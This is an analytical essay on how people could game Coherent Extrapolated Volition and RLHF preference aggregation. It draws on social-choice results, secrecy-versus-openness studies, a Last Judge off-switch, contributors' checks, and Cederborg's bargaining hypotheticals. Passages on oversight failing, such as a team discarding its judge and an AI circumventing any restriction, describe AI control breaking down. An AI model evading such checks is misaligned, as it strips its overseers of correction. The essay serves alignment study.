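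Ignoring how strongly people feel would also give some groups a reason to fight for control of the AI. Arbital argues that animal-rights activists needn't seize control, because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals, and even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. If the AI only counted heads, the activists would lose that assurance. So CEV has to give strong feelings more weight to prevent such fights, even though this invites exaggeration.

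The AI could limit inflation by scaling everyone's wishes to the same total, so that nobody could count as caring seven times as much as others about everything. But the trick with the parks and libraries would still work, and scaling would wrongly give a contented man's opinions about garden furniture the same total weight as the wishes of a woman in constant pain.

Yudkowsky also thinks the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so a group could fake a veto more easily than a mandate. He discounts muddled opposition too, so a propagandist could reduce the weight given to opponents without converting them, by confusing them until they contradicted themselves. Extrapolation might clear up much of this confusion, but it would have to do so for every opponent the propagandist had reached.

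Yudkowsky moved most of these rules out of the first round to avoid deadlock. If every change required a compromise, including changes to the rules themselves, people might never escape the programmers' original design. He therefore considered letting the winners rewrite the procedure completely if their win was strong enough. This would prevent deadlock but make cheating more rewarding, because a group that exaggerated just enough to cross the threshold could gain the right to write the next set of rules.

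### Strategic feedback in AI training

Developers already face a smaller version of this problem when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. When people disagree, the scores work like the result of a vote.

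*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this resembles a voting rule called the Borda count. If the developer has complete data and can give every answer its own score, the scores rank answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, which is the Borda ranking. The rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers with deep but narrow support.

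The Borda count, which gives an answer a point each time someone ranks it above another answer, is easy to manipulate. Suppose three people prefer answer A to answer B, and two prefer B to A. With only these two answers, A wins. Now someone adds C, a slightly worse copy of B. The three rank the answers A, B, C, and the two rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The three supporters of A can reverse this by pretending to prefer C to B, which gives A 6 points, C 5 and B 4. Halpern and colleagues worry about near-copies because language models produce so many of them.

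*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who give feedback to make the final model suit themselves. To make one of its examples concrete, suppose one labeller cares only about brevity and another only about sources. The first of two possible answers is worth half a point to each of them. The second is worth three quarters of a point to the labeller who likes brevity and nothing to the other. If both are honest, a system that maximises the total chooses the first answer. But the labeller who likes brevity can pretend to dislike sources as much as her colleague likes them. Their views on sources then cancel out and the system chooses the second answer, so she gains a quarter of a point and her colleague loses half a point.

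One liar can do much more damage when there are more labellers. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, she can eliminate almost all of the benefit to the group by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to no one.

The paper also proves that, with k labellers, any strategy-proof training method can do k times worse than the best available model. The proof turns an election into a training problem, so that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Suppose there are 100 labellers and the method always follows one of them. Her favourite answer is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the other 99, while her second choice is worth almost 1 to everybody. The method produces a total benefit of about 1 when nearly 100 was possible. Lotteries don't avoid this loss, because of cases like the hundred people who never get to watch the film they all like. More data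 doesn't help, since the loss can occur even with perfect information about everyone's preferences. However, this is the worst case over all possible preferences, and a typical loss could be much smaller.

Kleine Buening and colleagues get better results by further assuming that each labeller's view of an answer is a weighted sum of known features, and that the model can vary each feature independently. The second assumption fails if, for example, the model can only be briefer by leaving out sources. Their method estimates each labeller's weights, takes the median weight for every feature, and allows for uncertainty by planning for the worst plausible estimate. If the data cover the possible answers well, the limit on what a labeller can gain by lying roughly halves when the number of comparisons quadruples.

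They conclude that with enough labellers and comparisons, the method approaches the best possible model. That holds only if the median weight is close to the average, and it isn't when a few people feel much more strongly than the rest. Suppose 60 people give a feature a weight of +1, 10 give it −7, and 30 don't care. The average is −0.1 and the median is +1, so the method adds the feature when the best model would leave it out. More labellers in the same proportions would not change this. The method therefore fails in the kind of case Yudkowsky's rule about strong minorities is meant to handle.

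Wojtowicz and colleagues show that some ordinary training may already be strategy-proof. They consider developers who pool all the comparisons without recording who made them. If the labellers answer consistently, and the training questions resemble those the model will face later, the model has the same average effect on people as choosing a random labeller to settle each question. This result applies to a model that gives each answer about as often as people prefer it, so it does not contradict the Borda example. Halpern and colleagues note that further training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. If the model almost always gives the top-scoring answer, people again have a reason to manipulate the scores.

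Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested the random-labeller approach on real people's choices about kidney transplants, food donations, runaway trolleys and chatbot answers. It lost only a limited part of the possible benefit, because the data contained few cases in which a small group cared intensely and everyone else cared slightly. Still, some of the 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Small, intense minorities may be more common in choices about how everyone will live.

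Some researchers train a neural network to learn the rule and penalise it whenever a simulated participant finds a lie that gets it a better outcome. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that the search for lies can miss the most effective ones, so a rule may seem strategy-proof during training and then fail against a more capable liar. CEV's designers would have to assume that the liars might be extrapolated people who know everything the AI knows.

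### One person among eight billion

Most of these results say little about how much one person can achieve in a large population. Suppose the AI settles a yes-or-no question by majority, and each of the n other people is equally likely to be on either side. One person decides the result only if the others tie, and the chance of this is about

√(2 / (π × n))

If eight billion people are each equally likely to favour "yes" or "no", one person's chance of deciding the result is roughly 1 in 110,000. If each person instead has a 51% chance of favouring "yes", the odds against a tie are a number with almost 700,000 digits. In practice, nobody knows the balance of opinion so precisely, and Osborne shows that with this uncertainty, the chance of deciding the result falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people. For someone who thinks that any level of support between 40% and 60% is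 equally likely, the chance is about 5/n, or 1 in 1.6 billion.

A voter's chance of deciding the result measures both how much they could gain by cheating and how much influence they have if they are honest. If that chance is 1 in 1.6 billion, they have almost no selfish reason to lie, but their details and choices, which Yudkowsky hoped would play a role, also make almost no difference.

Altruists may still be tempted to cheat. An altruist who believes the right result would be worth $1,000 to each of eight billion people would value it at $8 trillion, so even a 1 in 1.6 billion chance of bringing it about would be worth $5,000. Osborne makes a similar point about why public-spirited people vote in large elections, and it applies equally to people who would cheat for what they see as the good of humanity.

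Groups can also sway the outcome when individuals can't. If 100,000 people who would have split evenly in the evenly balanced contest all take the same side, that side's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 87%, although they are only about one in 80,000 people. A movement of ten million would almost certainly win.

Having many participants also doesn't help when people's claims affect how the AI treats them personally. In *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019), the economists Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish examined under which rules the gains from lying disappear as the number of participants grows. The gains disappear in an auction where every winner pays the same price, because one bidder among thousands hardly affects that price, but they persist in some systems for assigning children to schools. If each school first admits the children who ranked it first, a family that honestly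 ranks a very popular school first may lose its place at its second choice too. The family gains by ranking a less popular school first, however many other families there are.

In CEV, a majority vote on a rule for everybody is like the auction. But if the AI also excuses people who object strongly enough, each person's exemption depends on their own apparent feelings, and exaggerating benefits them just as much among eight billion people as among ten. The same exemptions would also protect people with rare and important wishes, such as the small religious community that objects to an emergency measure.

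Designers could also limit each person's influence directly. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar proposed choosing by a lottery in which better-supported options have better odds. They set the odds so that no one person can multiply the chance of any result by more than e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε is a small number that the designers pick. If ε is one millionth, a person can raise the chance of a result by at most about a millionth of what it was, so lying could gain them very little.

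The limit grows quickly for groups, because k people acting together can multiply the chance of a result by up to e^(k × ε). For ten million people, that is e^10, or about 22,000, which is effectively no protection. If the designers reduced ε to one billionth, ten million people could change the chance of any result by only about 1%, but the lottery would then respond only weakly to people's wishes. In the standard version of McSherry and Talwar's method, an option that 60% of eight billion people preferred to its only rival would win just 69% of the time. An option that all of them preferred would still lose nearly 2% of the time.

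### Bargaining when the alternative is a lottery

The AI could also have the extrapolated people bargain until they all agreed on a plan. What they would accept depends on what happens if the talks fail. In Bostrom's original parliamentary model, negotiations start from a lottery in which each member has a chance of becoming dictator. Choosing a person at random looks fair and is strategy-proof as a voting rule, but it can be disastrous as a starting point for bargaining.

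In his 2023 note on Arbital about people who want harm for its own sake, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding the problem. Suppose such people are 1% of the population. If an ordinary person became dictator, the result would be worth +1 to each of the others. If one of the 1% did, it would be worth −100, because the same resources can do far more harm than good. For an ordinary person, the lottery is therefore worth

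0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

A future in which the 99% get nothing is worth 0 to them, which is slightly better than the lottery. They would therefore rather give up everything than accept the lottery, and the 1% can demand all the world's resources in return for not harming anybody. If only half a percent of people were like this, the lottery would be worth about +0.5 to the rest, and they would still concede about half of what they could have had.

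Reading minds more accurately would not solve this, because the 1% aren't bluffing. It might even make matters worse, because if the AI ignores false threats and yields to real ones, a ruthless group could gain by training its members to want to do harm. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody should use the lottery as a starting point. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

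Cederborg's remedy is to give each person influence over wishes that concern them. A simpler change would be for the AI to do nothing if the talks fail. The 1% could then threaten people only with what they can already do. But doing nothing is much worse for some people than for others. A woman dying of a disease that the AI could cure would accept almost any terms, while someone healthy and rich could wait for a better offer.

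## Deciding how much people may know about the procedure

People have to know something about a rule for combining wishes to exploit it. Ben could get the town to build the pool instead of the park only because he knew how the town would count the votes. Yudkowsky's answer to gaming relies on this, since he doesn't want to understand the link between his choices and the result well enough to be tempted to game it.

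He doesn't explain what would keep people from understanding the procedure. Perhaps nobody could predict how a choice affects the result, or perhaps only the AI could. Or the designers might refuse to tell anyone how the procedure works.

### Who could predict the effect of a choice

If extrapolation is chaotic enough, even the AI may have to run the whole procedure to find out what difference a choice makes. Nobody, including the programmers, could then plan to exploit it. But people would also be unable to use the influence they have, like the woman whose morning coffee decides the outcome.

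This protection also weakens when people act together. Suppose ten million people each spend a year with wolf campaigners. After extrapolation, 55% of them want stronger protection for wolves than they would have wanted without that year, and 45% want weaker protection. Nobody can predict which way a given person will go, so each person has only slightly better than even odds of helping the cause. But the movement can expect a net gain of about one million votes, give or take a few thousand.

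If only the AI can predict the effect of a choice, ordinary people can't plan around it. But their better-informed extrapolated selves could, and other groups may have powerful AI systems of their own. A government could simulate a few thousand citizens, test different advertising campaigns on the simulations, and run the most effective one on the real population. It wouldn't need to predict any individual, as long as it could tell which campaign moved the average most. Keeping the procedure opaque would then remove ordinary people's small temptations to game it, but leave the government's advantage intact. Opacity would also make the campaign harder to notice, because nobody else would know what to look for.

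The government couldn't check its predictions against the real procedure, because the first round happens only once. But careful designers would run trials, and anyone who got hold of the results could use them to correct their own model.

Hiding the procedure is easier than making it unpredictable, but the programmers would still know how it works, and one of them could sell the information. Outsiders may also work it out. One fraudster spent several months using 30 SIM cards to decipher the algorithm a digital lender in Africa used to approve loans, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. He could test his guesses because the lender kept making decisions. People trying to game CEV would get no such feedback unless they could see the trials.

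### What people do when they have to guess

Keeping a rule secret doesn't stop people from acting on guesses about it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a lender that expects applicants to make themselves look more creditworthy than they are, and so sets a higher bar than it would if nobody did. Creditworthy applicants who know the rule can adjust enough to clear the bar. If they don't know it, they have to infer it from what happened to people they know, and they may fall short.

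Ghalme and colleagues tested this by simulating applicants with data from 20,222 loan applications on the lending site Prosper. When applicants had seen only a few other people's results, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points. It still lowered accuracy by about four points when they had seen 4,096 results. With few results to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have succeeded under an open rule failed under the secret one. One simulated applicant would have got her loan if she had reported her details honestly. But the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she changed her details and lost the loan. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where secrecy reduced errors.

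The same thing could happen in CEV if the AI expected people to exaggerate. Suppose it assumes that everyone claims to care twice as much as they do, so it halves every claim. People who know this will double their claims and end up with the right weight, while honest people who don't will get half the weight they should.

Giving people rough hints might not be much better. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) models people who receive an unreliable signal about a scoring rule. If they take the signal at face value, the gaps between groups can grow without limit. If they allow for its unreliability, the gaps stay bounded and are often smallest when the rule is partly disclosed.

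People may also keep reacting to old rules. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of earlier ones, which weakens the guarantee on how many mistakes the decision-maker will make. Similarly, some of Yudkowsky's readers might prepare for the coherence rules in the 2004 essay, although most of these no longer apply to the first round.

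### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested hidden and open rules on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, such as when they made calls and sent texts. It imitated the apps that lenders in Kenya use to decide who gets credit. Each week, the app offered participants a "challenge" with a payment.

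To measure how easily people could change each behaviour, the researchers used challenges that paid for a single one, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Each extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, though this estimate is imprecise. Each extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability could change their behaviour about twice as easily as someone at the 10th. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), the researchers had briefed everyone on ways to change their behaviour, to imitate what people would eventually learn for themselves.

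Other challenges came closer to CEV, because they rewarded people for seeming to be a certain kind of person. For example, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the algorithm classified them as high earners. The researchers told some participants only this, and told others the formula as well, in everyday language. In one example from Björkegren and colleagues, the payment was 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every ten calls made. Participants who were told the formula also had a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn if they behaved differently.

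The standard formula for high earners rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. People who hadn't seen it made about five fewer calls than usual and sent about 12 more texts, so they lost money on both. People who had seen it made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. Any of these changes could be due to chance, but the pattern is clearer across all the challenges of this kind. When people knew the formula, 75% of the estimated changes were in the direction that earned money, compared with 39% when they didn't. Among people who didn't know it, 21% of the changes were clearly in the wrong direction and only 14% clearly in the right one. People still tried to guess the formula when it was secret, and secrecy protected it mainly because they guessed badly.

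The researchers also built a rule designed to account for manipulation. They used the single-behaviour challenges to predict how people would respond to any formula, then chose the one that would work best after people had responded. For high earners, it gave outgoing texts about a quarter of their previous weight and gave no weight to incoming texts.

The researchers compared the rules by measuring how far each payment was from what the person should have received given their real characteristics. The standard rule's typical error was $3.78 when hidden and $4.64 when open, an increase of 23%. The rule designed to account for manipulation had an error of $4.13 when open, which is 9.3% more than the standard rule's error when hidden and 11% more than its own error of $3.71 when hidden.

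So designers can make openness much less harmful by relying less on whatever is easiest to fake. In CEV, the AI might give old private letters more weight than recent public declarations. But Björkegren and colleagues found out what was easy to fake by paying people to change how they used their phones. CEV's designers could hardly pay people to change their deepest wishes and measure how much money it took. The stakes in the experiment were also small, and the algorithm was poor at recognising high earners to begin with, since phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in people's incomes.

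### Keeping quiet about the reasoning and the answer

Yudkowsky has another reason for silence, unrelated to gaming. He guesses that people would be worse off if CEV argued with them or even displayed its reasoning. He thinks people should invent their own philosophies. If they got used to asking their volition instead, they might one day get no answer, because asking was the only method they had left.

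But if people later live under CEV, he wants its background rules to be simple enough for them to learn, so that they can "understand, predict, and manipulate their world". His worry about dependence is a reason to keep the AI's moral arguments private, but not to hide whom the AI counts or how it combines their wishes.

On Arbital, he points out that people can agree on a method more easily before they know its answer. He imagines two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and neither would accept a figure in between. But they could agree to program in good rules for weighing evidence, and he says this would be easier if the AI hadn't produced an answer yet or didn't tell them what it was.

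Those two conditions are different. Scientists who agree on an experiment in advance expect to see the result afterwards, and they have good reason to accept it if they still think the method was sound. Their agreement is much weaker if they would accept the method only as long as nobody told them the result. Arbital also expresses the hope that people can set up checks now to ensure that whoever builds the AI later is still working on CEV. Those checks would require someone outside the project to know what the builders were doing.

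### The case for publicity

In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public, for example because everyone would resist the plan and defeat it if they knew about it. A project that extrapolated everyone's volition in secret because the public would otherwise stop it would fail this test.

Announcing a procedure but keeping the date of the reading secret is easier to defend. Teachers hide exam questions until the day of the exam, and students know this and understand why. The philosopher David Luban argues that a secret policy can be acceptable if the decision to keep it secret could itself survive publicity. CEV's designers could meet this standard by telling people what they were hiding and why, and when they would reveal it.

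John Rawls asks for more. In his just society, everyone accepts the same principles of justice, knows that everyone else does too, and has good reason to believe that the main institutions follow those principles. Rawls also imagines people choosing the principles without knowing their own place in society, which resembles Arbital's point about agreeing before the answer is known. But he doesn't think this ignorance justifies hiding the principles afterwards.

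The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that it might sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Bernard Williams called this sort of view "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors, and objected to arrangements in which only a select group knows the real principles. Yudkowsky doesn't claim such a privilege, since he says that he too shouldn't know how to manipulate his own vote. But the people who write and test the procedure will understand it far better than everyone else.

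Whoever runs the procedure would also have a reason to exaggerate the danger of gaming. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that organisations sometimes cite this danger to hide bias or careless work. They would start with an algorithm's error rates for different groups, because publishing these doesn't help anyone cheat. If the rates look suspicious, the organisation would have to explain them or disclose more. They also propose giving different information to different audiences, so a regulator might see details that applicants don't.

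Designers couldn't check extrapolated votes in this way, but they could test the AI on easier predictions, such as how people's opinions will change after they learn a particular fact. If its predictions were much less accurate for poor people than for rich people, outsiders would have good reason to worry about the extrapolated votes too.

Secrecy can also make people distrust a sound procedure. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices that other people might have manipulated. Suspicion of manipulation made managers trust the prices less and choose worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated anything. People would probably be much more suspicious of a secret extrapolation, since they would have no independent way to check the result.

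### Open rules that people still try to game

If the rule gave nobody a reason to lie, designers could publish it and advise everyone to be honest. But many people don't follow such advice even when it is correct.

Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied admissions to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel. Applicants ranked the places they wanted and were assigned by an algorithm that made honest ranking their best strategy. At some programmes, applicants could rank the same place with and without a scholarship as separate options. The scholarships had no conditions, so applicants had no good reason to prefer the place without one. Yet nearly a fifth of the relevant applicants ranked the unfunded place higher or left the funded one off their list. Weaker applicants were more likely to do this. Some may have thought that asking for less would improve their chances, or may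 have wanted to avoid the disappointment of being turned down.

Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek ran an experiment with 1,714 medical students who had just used a similar system to apply for hospital jobs. In a comparable task with real money at stake, 23% misrepresented their preferences.

An AI that read people's wishes directly would avoid some of these mistakes. If it could see which job a student wanted, it wouldn't matter that she had filled in the form badly. But people might still spend a year making themselves miserable about wolves because they wrongly believed that exaggerating would help them.

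In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard than strategy-proofness, one that people could recognise more easily. Under an "obviously strategy-proof" procedure, from the point where being honest and lying first require different choices, the worst possible outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best possible outcome of lying. You can see that honesty is best without working out what everyone else might do.

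Li tested this with groups of four people choosing among cash prizes. In one version, they submitted rankings, and a computer gave each person in turn the highest-ranked prize still available. In the other, they took turns picking from the prizes that were left. Honesty is the best strategy in both versions, and they should produce the same results. But about 36% of the ranking games ended differently than they would have if everyone had played that strategy, compared with about 7% of the turn-taking games.

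Few rules that would suit CEV meet Li's standard. Under the median rule, the woman who wants 60% of the land kept wild could honestly ask for 60% and get nothing, if most of the others wanted none. If the others voted differently, she could ask for 100% and get exactly 60%. Honesty is still her best strategy, but to see why, she has to compare the two answers for each possible set of votes.

An obviously strategy-proof alternative would raise the amount one point at a time until anyone said stop. If the amount has reached 40% and the woman lets it continue, the worst that can happen is that someone else stops it there, so she has no reason to stop it early. But this gives every person on Earth a veto. If designers required 10% of people to say stop, the rule would no longer be obviously strategy-proof, because the amount might rise far past 60% after she had asked to stop it.

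Even an ordinary yes-or-no vote fails Li's standard, because someone who wants yes could vote honestly and get no, or vote dishonestly and get yes. Yet most people can see that they should vote for the option they prefer, so designers needn't reject every rule that fails the standard.

Explaining the procedure better may also help. Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and colleagues found in a 2024 experiment that many people could learn how a matching procedure worked without realising that honesty was their best strategy. Describing the procedure as a menu of options set by other people's reports helped them realise this. The average effect on behaviour was small, but people who understood well why honesty was best were usually honest.

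### What to publish and when

The strongest argument for secrecy applies only until the AI has read people's wishes. After that, nobody can change their contribution to the first round, so designers can publish much more.

Before the reading, designers should tell people whom the AI will count, what kind of evidence it will use, and how it will combine their wishes. Well-resourced groups could probably work out much of this anyway, and publishing it would help everyone else notice what those groups were doing. Designers could hide the date of the reading, as long as they said they were hiding it. If people knew only that it would happen sometime in the next ten years, anyone who wanted to fake devotion to a cause might have to keep it up for a decade. Designers shouldn't offer anything like the Kenyan calculator, which would show each person how a particular change in their life would affect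 their vote.

The programmers could let independent inspectors examine the code in advance. The AI could read the inspectors and programmers first, to keep them from using what they learned to improve their own votes. This would be only a partial safeguard, because they might still help their friends.

Designers could also publish a digital fingerprint of the code before the reading and release the code afterwards. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anybody altered the code. People could then confirm that the designers hadn't rewritten the rules after seeing whom the rules favoured. The designers would have to release the code before the AI acted on the result, so that people could still address any faults they found.

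A hidden reading gives people no voice, even if it records their wishes perfectly. They would need a separate way to express a view knowingly, preferably by answering a few simple questions under a rule that everyone understands. Someone who wanted to protect wolves could then say so openly, and her answer would have a known effect. She would have less reason to change herself to try to influence a reading she didn't understand.

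This arrangement would be harder to repeat, because once designers had published the code from the first round, people could study it and prepare for a second. The longer it took before direct voting could replace extrapolation, the more often designers would need a new way to stop people from gaming the extrapolation.

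## Giving each person a say over the result

If the AI infers people's wishes in secret and gets them wrong, those people cannot object. Designers could let someone veto the result before it takes effect. That power could go to a single judge, to the people who built the AI, or to everyone the result affects. Later, people might take over the decisions themselves by voting.

A simple power to refuse is hard to game. Someone who is shown one finished plan, and knows that no other will be offered, has no reason to reject it if she likes it or accept it if she doesn't. But if a refusal leads to a second offer, she may turn down a good plan in the hope of a better one.

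### A single judge

Yudkowsky worries that the procedure could work exactly as designed and still harm people. To guard against this, the programmers could look at the predicted result before letting the AI act on it. Or they could appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the result and answer 1 for go or 0 for stop.

A yes-or-no verdict is enough to prevent a disaster, and it gives the judge little power to shape the future. Yudkowsky thinks programmers who adjusted a running CEV would be taking over the world, but he would let them abandon a project they want no part of: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He says stopping would leave humanity no worse off than before, but that is true only if humanity didn't need the AI. If a rival were about to release a dangerous AI, stopping this one by mistake could kill everybody.

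People who look at the result may also be tempted to override it for bad reasons. Arbital describes a hypothetical in which ancient Greeks build a superintelligence. If they look, they may be horrified that nobody in the future dies gloriously in battle and change the result, but if they refuse to look on principle, they may miss a fault that turns their world into paperclips.

Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad slavery had ended, but interracial marriage would disgust most of them, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He thinks something about our own future is bound to horrify us, however well things go.

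A judge's horror at the result is poor evidence that anything has gone wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI follows infants' own volitions so literally that they never grow into human adults. The judge sees the weeping parents, reads the wise philosophical justifications, and must decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, but he says if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get them all right. A cautious judge might stop the AI only for results that are terrible by almost any standard, such as everyone's death, but would then let subtler mistakes through.

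Designers could extrapolate the judge too, so that the judge understood the future better. Thomas Cederborg, who found the problem with bargaining from a lottery, examines this version in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023). In his example, designers misunderstand what a human mind is, so when they try to extrapolate a man called Steve, the AI extrapolates something slightly different. The resulting mind knows it didn't come from a human, and feels so uncomfortable about interfering with a human project that it approves everything. The living Steve doesn't notice the problem, and the AI has no reason to object. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that a judge may miss a mistake when the judge and the result depend on the same wrong assumption.

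The team could also remove the judge. Cederborg imagines sensible programmers racing a rival whose AI would be far worse. Their judge keeps saying "stop", so they conclude that the switch is faulty and launch without it.

To keep the judge from steering, Arbital suggests putting the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop". The programmers would then learn only that the answer was no, and the judge couldn't tell them what to change. But a judge who would be killed for saying "stop" has a strong reason to say "go". If the programmers revise the design after every refusal, a succession of judges could still influence the result by rejecting each version until they liked one. Arbital warns against making a dozen attempts at defining CEV for another reason: the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose flaws were all hidden.

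A Last Judge gives no one else a say over the result. Cederborg thinks the judge could save an ordinary person from a terrible outcome, but might also make things worse for him. The judge might catch one technical failure after another until the designers built what they intended, which could be very bad for people who had no influence over it.

### The people who built the AI

In the contributors' check, the extrapolated selves of the project's contributors approve or reject the result, so no living person has to look at it. These selves should understand a future that would bewilder a living judge, and the living programmers are never tempted to meddle. The AI deletes these selves' thoughts about what would follow a rejection, so they can't easily hold out for something better.

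In Arbital's example, Fred funds the project, Grace works on it, and Evelyn has decided not to oppose it. Alice has done nothing for it. Her extrapolated vote counts as much as theirs towards the first result, but she has no part in the check. Most of humanity would be in Alice's position, including every baby and everybody who had never heard of the project. It isn't clear whether Evelyn's restraint would count as a contribution.

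Arbital argues that fairness doesn't require the contributors to run a result they hate, because "our own power may not be used against us". This is a good reason to let contributors refuse, since nobody should have to build something they find monstrous, but it is a weaker reason to let only them refuse, because the AI's power could be used against Alice too. The contributors might well approve a result that was comfortable for them and dreadful for a small community with no members among them.

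The check also depends on how the AI measures contributions. Arbital suggests some mixture of what people achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. These measures can rank people in opposite orders. Suppose a billionaire with $100 billion gives $10 million, and a nurse with $1,000 gives $100. The billionaire counts for 100,000 times as much as the nurse if the AI measures the amount given, but the nurse counts for 1,000 times as much as the billionaire if it measures the share of their wealth. If amounts mattered most, rich people could buy control of the check with a large donation shortly before the launch.

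### A say over wishes about yourself

Cederborg wants to protect everyone the AI affects, whether or not they helped build it. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), he imagines a parliament in which each person has a delegate who represents them perfectly. A few fanatics consider everyone else a heretic who deserves to suffer. They would prefer the worst punishment the AI can devise but would accept a milder one if it were much more likely. The delegates have to negotiate as if a lottery might settle the vote, so the heretics' own delegates agree to the milder punishment.

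For each heretic, the AI creates and tortures a vast number of minds, designed so that this heretic will care about them as much as possible. The heretics accept this because the AI can devise something far worse. In a variation Cederborg gives in the comments on the post, the fanatics spare any heretic who agrees to convert, and the converts vote to let the AI torture the rest.

One commenter objected that fanatics are rare and that probably nobody would still want eternal torture on reflection. Cederborg replied that this kind of bargaining rewards cruelty in any population, and that the reward grows with the harm someone wants to do. This answers the point about rarity well but not the point about reflection, because if extrapolation left nobody with a wish to hurt others, there would be no cruelty to reward.

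Cederborg's remedy is for the AI to count a wish about Steve only if the wish expresses concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it. Everyone else gets the same protection. The fanatics' wish to hurt heretics fails both tests, so the AI ignores it and the heretics have no reason to make concessions. Steve can influence the result without seeing it or casting a vote, because the AI works out what he would approve of.

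In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that no individual is safe without this kind of influence. If designers replaced the lottery with a rule that always chose the option that beats every other by a majority, a bloc of 51% who agreed about everything could have the AI torture the other 49%, even if the bloc only thought it would be "sort of nice". In ordinary politics, the bloc would probably hold back for fear of a civil war, but a powerful enough AI would remove that risk. Cederborg adds that an AI clever enough to get round any restriction will find a way to do what it wants to Steve, so what happens to him depends on which wishes about him the AI adopts.

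Cederborg also argues that no version of CEV can give people this influence. In one example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he no longer likes it. They all care about this equally, and nobody cares about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, so it can't also give him a say over wishes about himself, which would require leaving him alone.

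Although the example shows that CEV can't guarantee Dave's protection, it doesn't show that CEV would probably harm him. Real people care about autonomy and might protect him on reflection. The victims of the 51% would also object very strongly, and under the 2004 coherence rules their objections could block a weak majority. But if those rules don't apply in the first round, Steve would have to trust that most people are decent on reflection, without being able to check beforehand.

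### Deciding which wishes are about whom

Cederborg admits that many cases are unclear. Suppose Steve burns tyres in his garden and his neighbour wants him to stop. Her wish is about Steve, he doesn't approve of it, and it doesn't come from concern for him, so the AI ignores it. But if she says she wants to breathe clean air, her wish is about herself and the AI can count it. Steve's wish to burn tyres is partly about her lungs, so perhaps she can block it. If the AI ignores both wishes, whatever was already happening will continue. The economist Ronald Coase made a similar point about pollution in 1960, when he wrote that protecting one neighbour means restricting the other.

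The exception for well-being also lets the AI act without Steve's approval. If Dave smoked, and everyone else wanted the AI to remove his desire for cigarettes because they cared about his health, the AI could count their wish even if he objected. But an inquisitor might also sincerely want to torture a heretic to save the heretic's soul. Extrapolation might correct the inquisitor's theology, but the AI would still need some standard of well-being. If that standard isn't Steve's own, he loses part of the control the rule was supposed to give him.

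The rule also doesn't protect minds that don't exist yet. A sadist might want to create new minds and torture them for his own pleasure, not to upset any living person. No existing person could block this wish on the grounds that it is about them. Cederborg presents individual influence as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

Another approach would define what belongs to a person without asking whom a wish is about. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* suggests protecting the boundaries that keep things intact, such as a bacterium's membrane or a nation's borders. A human mind similarly needs to keep out manipulation. This might settle the dispute about tyres, because the smoke enters the neighbour's body. It could also protect newly created minds, if the AI recognised their boundaries. But it helps Steve less if he cares most about things outside his body and mind,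 such as his parents' graves.

### Holding out for a better deal

Suppose 100 people each hold a veto over a plan worth 10 to each of them, or 1,000 in total. One woman refuses to approve it unless she gets half the total. If the others give in, she gets 500 and the other 99 get about 5.05 each. That is only about half of what they expected, but they would get nothing without the plan, so they have a reason to accept her demand.

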